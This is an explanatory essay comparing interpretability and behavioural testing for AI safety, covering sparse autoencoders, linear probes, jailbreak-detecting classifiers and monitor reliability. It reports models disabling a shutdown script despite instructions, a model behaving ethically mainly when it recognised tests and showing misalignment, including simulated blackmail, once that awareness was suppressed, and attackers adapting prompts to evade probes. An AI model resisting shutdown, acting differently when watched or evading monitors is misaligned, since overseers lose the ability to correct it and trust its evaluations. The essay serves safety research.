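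The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal, where a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

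They had explained the behaviour without looking inside the network. But the explanation has limited scope, because Palisade, a group that studies such behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive model can fake its answers more easily than its internal computations. He now thinks he was holding behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Interpretability tools miss things, researchers have no correct answer to check their results against, and failing to find a deceptive mechanism doesn't show that none exists. A capable model might also make its computations hard to read. Nanda expects neither interpretability nor behavioural methods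 to be highly reliable for superintelligent systems, and recommends combining several methods that fail in different ways.

The benefit of adding a second monitor depends on how much its failures differ from the first's. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, only 1% of dangerous actions get past both. If they miss the same actions, the second monitor adds nothing.

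Critics of the pragmatic position doubt that researchers can choose important work by its expected payoff. One reader remarked that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. Google DeepMind's researchers accept that undirected work may produce the largest breakthroughs, and think some people should do it. They mainly claim that the field already has enough of it, though they admit this is hard to measure. They also warn that a proxy task can mislead, since a lie detector that only recognises explicit plans to lie could pass its test perfectly and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

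### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported one of the experiments that changed the team's mind. It compared SAEs with linear probes for detecting requests with harmful intent, including kinds that were absent from the training data. The researchers expected a probe restricted to a few SAE features to do better on these new kinds, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

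They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get round a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text, but the only instruction was to count its words. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and harmless instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals. All the activations came from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

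The metric was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ordinary linear probe reached 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 SAE features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on new ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half the gap.

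Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. The AUROC of these probes was 0.002 lower than that of probes on the original activations for familiar kinds of prompts and 0.048 lower for new ones. A researcher who had tested only on familiar prompts would therefore have thought the information missing from the reconstructions was safe to discard.

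The SAE helped reveal a flaw in the data. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Marks, an interpretability researcher, thinks the experiment shows less about SAEs than it seems to, because it tested whether a classifier generalises better when it uses only a few sensible concepts. Even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly into understandable features might not have beaten the linear probe. Marks also doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability if nobody examines the direction it found. On this view, the result suggests that detecting harmful requests doesn't require interpretability of any kind.

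Another reader suggested that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the one in the datasets. If so, an SAE that captured the model's concept would match human labels less well but predict the model's behavior better, so predicting refusals would be a fairer test. This objection matters for functional recovery, which aims to describe what the network computes, whether or not that matches a human category.

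Still, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They found no consistent advantage for SAEs over simple baselines, and they could also find faulty data without SAEs. Kantamneni and Engels had first presented the project as a success, but after more experiments they changed the title of their post and described the results as "substantially more negative".

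### Where the probes failed

Later studies also showed that linear probes are less dependable than a score of 0.999 suggests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The probes were at least 98% accurate on prompts from the same datasets as their training data. On harmful requests from other datasets, no probe recognised more than 44%, and one recognised none.

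To find out why, Wang and colleagues changed the content of harmful requests but kept their grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When the researchers also reworded them, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes seem to have learned the phrasing of the harmful datasets more than the meaning of the requests. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on familiar datasets.

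The conflict with Smith and colleagues' result is partly due to the data. Smith and colleagues removed formatting differences and trained on harmless prompts that looked harmful, which makes phrasing a less reliable clue. The scores also differ, because accuracy depends on the threshold above which a probe flags a prompt, while AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks prompts.

But a badly placed threshold can't explain the worst failures. The probe that flagged none of the harmful requests in one new dataset flagged 10.2% of the harmless prompts in another. The flagged prompts all scored higher than all the harmful requests, so the AUROC for these two datasets can't be above 0.90.

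*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) confirms that a threshold chosen on one dataset doesn't suit another. On an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The study also bears on Gao's argument about future models, because probes trained on a base model ranked prompts about as well in two successors, even though further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35°. A simple tool can therefore keep working after some changes to a model, at least when the new model starts from the old one's weights.

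Google DeepMind has nevertheless put probes to practical use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. At first, probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Suppose a probe gives 50 suspicious tokens a score of 1 and all others 0. The average score is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.005 in one of 10,000. Several of the new designs use the highest-scoring token or short passage instead of the average, so harmless text doesn't dilute the signal.

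The best probes were about as accurate as a language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues passed the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe results to a language model and got a lower error rate than with either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. The new probe designs did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted their prompts to evade them. Probes are a useful first filter, but a prompt that no probe flags may still be dangerous.

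### Whether danger lies in what a summary drops

A summary is most likely to omit rare behaviour, and a rare failure can still be catastrophic, like the valve opening at 862 in the parity example. This is probably the best reason to insist on functional recovery.

Google DeepMind's researchers partly accept the premise. They think networks have some legible structure, which produces the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. Interpretability's successes so far have come from the legible structure. The researchers are willing to ignore the heuristics, or to set limits on their effects, even if they never fully understand the networks.

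The risk of leaving out the tail depends on the kind of danger. A model that deceives its developers over many conversations has to form plans and keep track of what the developers know. The machinery for this would probably be prominent enough to appear in a good summary, and Nanda guesses so too, though he isn't sure. A harmful response to one unusual trigger doesn't need such machinery, so it could lie entirely in the tail.

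In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott use the edge-case argument against mechanistic interpretability as a whole. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up less than a kilobyte. They reason that if such a short explanation captured the model's behaviour, a much simpler model could probably do the same work. Compression may preserve the core features, but it loses the many cases that no simple rule covers, and the risks often lie in those cases.

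They recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracking molecules. In their preferred method, *representation engineering*, researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns.

These two claims are hard to reconcile. A pattern for honesty is also a compressed description, and it usually leaves out more than a circuit does. If losing edge cases makes a circuit unsuitable for safety, it should count against the pattern too. Weather forecasters can ignore individual molecules because their effects largely average out, but the edge cases that matter are the ones whose effects don't, so the comparison with weather doesn't resolve the problem. The linear probes for harmful requests were also high-level descriptions, and many failed when the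 wording or length of the prompts changed.

Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that representation engineering is mainly a way to control a model. Developers can strengthen honesty, check whether the model complies and adjust it again, without explaining every case. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an older forum post, makes a related case for high-level methods. It argues that detailed internal data are unlikely to reveal how a complex agent will behave, but that coarse models have a realistic chance of making limited predictions that hold in new situations.

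That reply makes the recommendation reasonable for typical behaviour, but testing still has to find the edge cases. The edge-case argument therefore gives no reason to prefer high-level descriptions to mechanistic ones. It applies to any explanation short enough to read, unless its scope is narrow enough to contain few exceptions.

### A neuron described by three features

A study of brain cells shows how much a narrow scope can help. *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons* (Bast, Fruengel and colleagues, 2024) starts with detailed simulations of cells in the part of a rat's brain that responds to its whiskers. Each of these cells receives thousands of signals per second along its branches. Excitatory signals make the cell more likely to fire, and inhibitory signals make it less likely.

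The researchers searched the simulations for whatever best predicted firing. Three features were enough: the number of excitatory and inhibitory connections that had just been active, their distance from the cell body, and the time since the cell last fired. The reduced model adds up the recent signals,

N = Σ w(distance) · v(time),

with separate weights w and v for excitatory and inhibitory signals. It then subtracts a penalty if the cell has just fired and converts the result into a probability of firing. Signals from more than about 500 micrometres away count for almost nothing, and excitatory signals count most about 4 milliseconds after they arrive.

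For the first cell, the reduced model predicted with 96.7% accuracy whether the cell would fire within 25 milliseconds of a whisker's movement. This was the best result among seven simulated cells, for which the average was 90.9% and the lowest was 85.0%. The reduced models predicted simulated responses rather than recordings from living cells, although the simulated responses had a similar distribution to real ones.

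The mechanisms that the short description left out were active. In one set of simulations, calcium-driven electrical spikes occurred in the cell's branches in 18% of trials. The reduced model was 86% accurate in those trials and 90% accurate in the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In this condition, one could therefore ignore the calcium spikes without losing much accuracy.

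The condition covered only anaesthetised rats and the passive movement of one whisker at a time. In awake rats, the cells fire in rapid bursts more often, and the reduced models can't reproduce these bursts. Bast and colleagues mention that another group needed a seven-layer artificial network to imitate a single neuron over a wide range of inputs. Bast's group chose to give up that generality for a description that people could understand.

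Safety researchers could make the same choice and study what a model does in one dangerous situation instead of everything it does. But while an experimenter can easily tell whether a rat is awake, a developer may not know whether a new prompt belongs to the situation the explanation covers.

### Steering a model that recognised its tests

Anthropic used a very partial description of Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it assessed the model before its release in 2025. According to Google DeepMind researchers, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

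Anthropic's researchers looked for a direction in the activations that represented this awareness. The best one came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. The researchers could subtract this direction while the model ran without working out how the model recognised a test. When they did, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that the original tests had measured the model's awareness of being tested instead of its alignment.

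The tests are artificial, so the 8% figure doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. If the direction also contains something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could cause the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind's researchers doubt that this happened but think it's important to check. Other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more willing to blackmail people in a simulated scenario, so the result depended on which direction the researchers chose. The experiment gave good reason to distrust the 0% figure, but it couldn't show how the model would behave after release.

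### Four safety questions

Much of the disagreement comes from people asking different questions. Someone who wants to know why a model behaved strangely needs a hypothesis, and a compressed abstraction is usually enough to form one. The question-mark feature was useful even though the SAE that contained it had lost information. A false hypothesis wastes time but does little harm if researchers test it, which is why natural language autoencoders can be helpful despite their confabulations. The main risk is that researchers won't form hypotheses about the parts an abstraction omits.

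Detecting a known problem may not require an explanation. If developers have enough labelled examples, they can train a probe, provided they also check it on the kinds of prompts users send. Marks thinks interpretability becomes more valuable when no available data isolate the problem. For example, a model might report what it believes or what it thinks a person believes. The two mechanisms give the same answer whenever the person is right.

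Marks and colleagues had tried a simpler case, a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They identified and removed the gender features without labelled data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well too, so the task was easier than they had thought, but Marks still considers the approach sound. An explanation for this purpose can omit most of the network, but it must be faithful to the two mechanisms it is supposed to distinguish.

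Ruling out a problem is much harder, because it requires functional recovery over the whole scope, or at least a limit on the harm the residual could do. Some researchers hoped that SAEs would make this possible by listing all of a model's features for people to check, a plan Marks calls "enumerative safety". The plan fails if a dangerous feature is missing from the list.

Behavioural testing has a similar gap. If a model passes a million independent random tests, we can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about three inputs in a million. At a billion requests a day, that would allow up to about 3,000 failures daily, even if the requests resembled the tests. Low-probability estimation is an attempt to do better without a full proof.

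Google DeepMind's researchers avoid this question in the companion to their pragmatic vision. They consider interpretability good at qualitative insight but weak at being complete or precise, so they aim for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". If a model inserts a security flaw into important code, they want enough evidence to tell whether it was scheming or confused. This is a sensible use of partial methods, but it begins only after someone has noticed the incident, so it gives no assurance about a model that has not yet misbehaved.

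Predicting behaviour on new inputs falls between these cases. A short explanation can do this if it is faithful to the mechanism and the parts it omits remain unimportant on those inputs. The explanation of the bracket-counting circuit correctly predicted mistakes on long lists. The three-feature description of a neuron would fail in an awake rat, and a transcoder feature that had memorised a familiar input could give the wrong answer when the input changed. Researchers therefore have to test an explanation outside the conditions where they found it and report where it fails.

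One reader of Gao's essay asked whether a network might have a good explanation for each small region of its data but none for all of them together. People could still use the regional explanations to predict a model's behaviour if they could tell which region each new input belonged to. To rule out a danger, they would also have to show that the regions covered every possible input.
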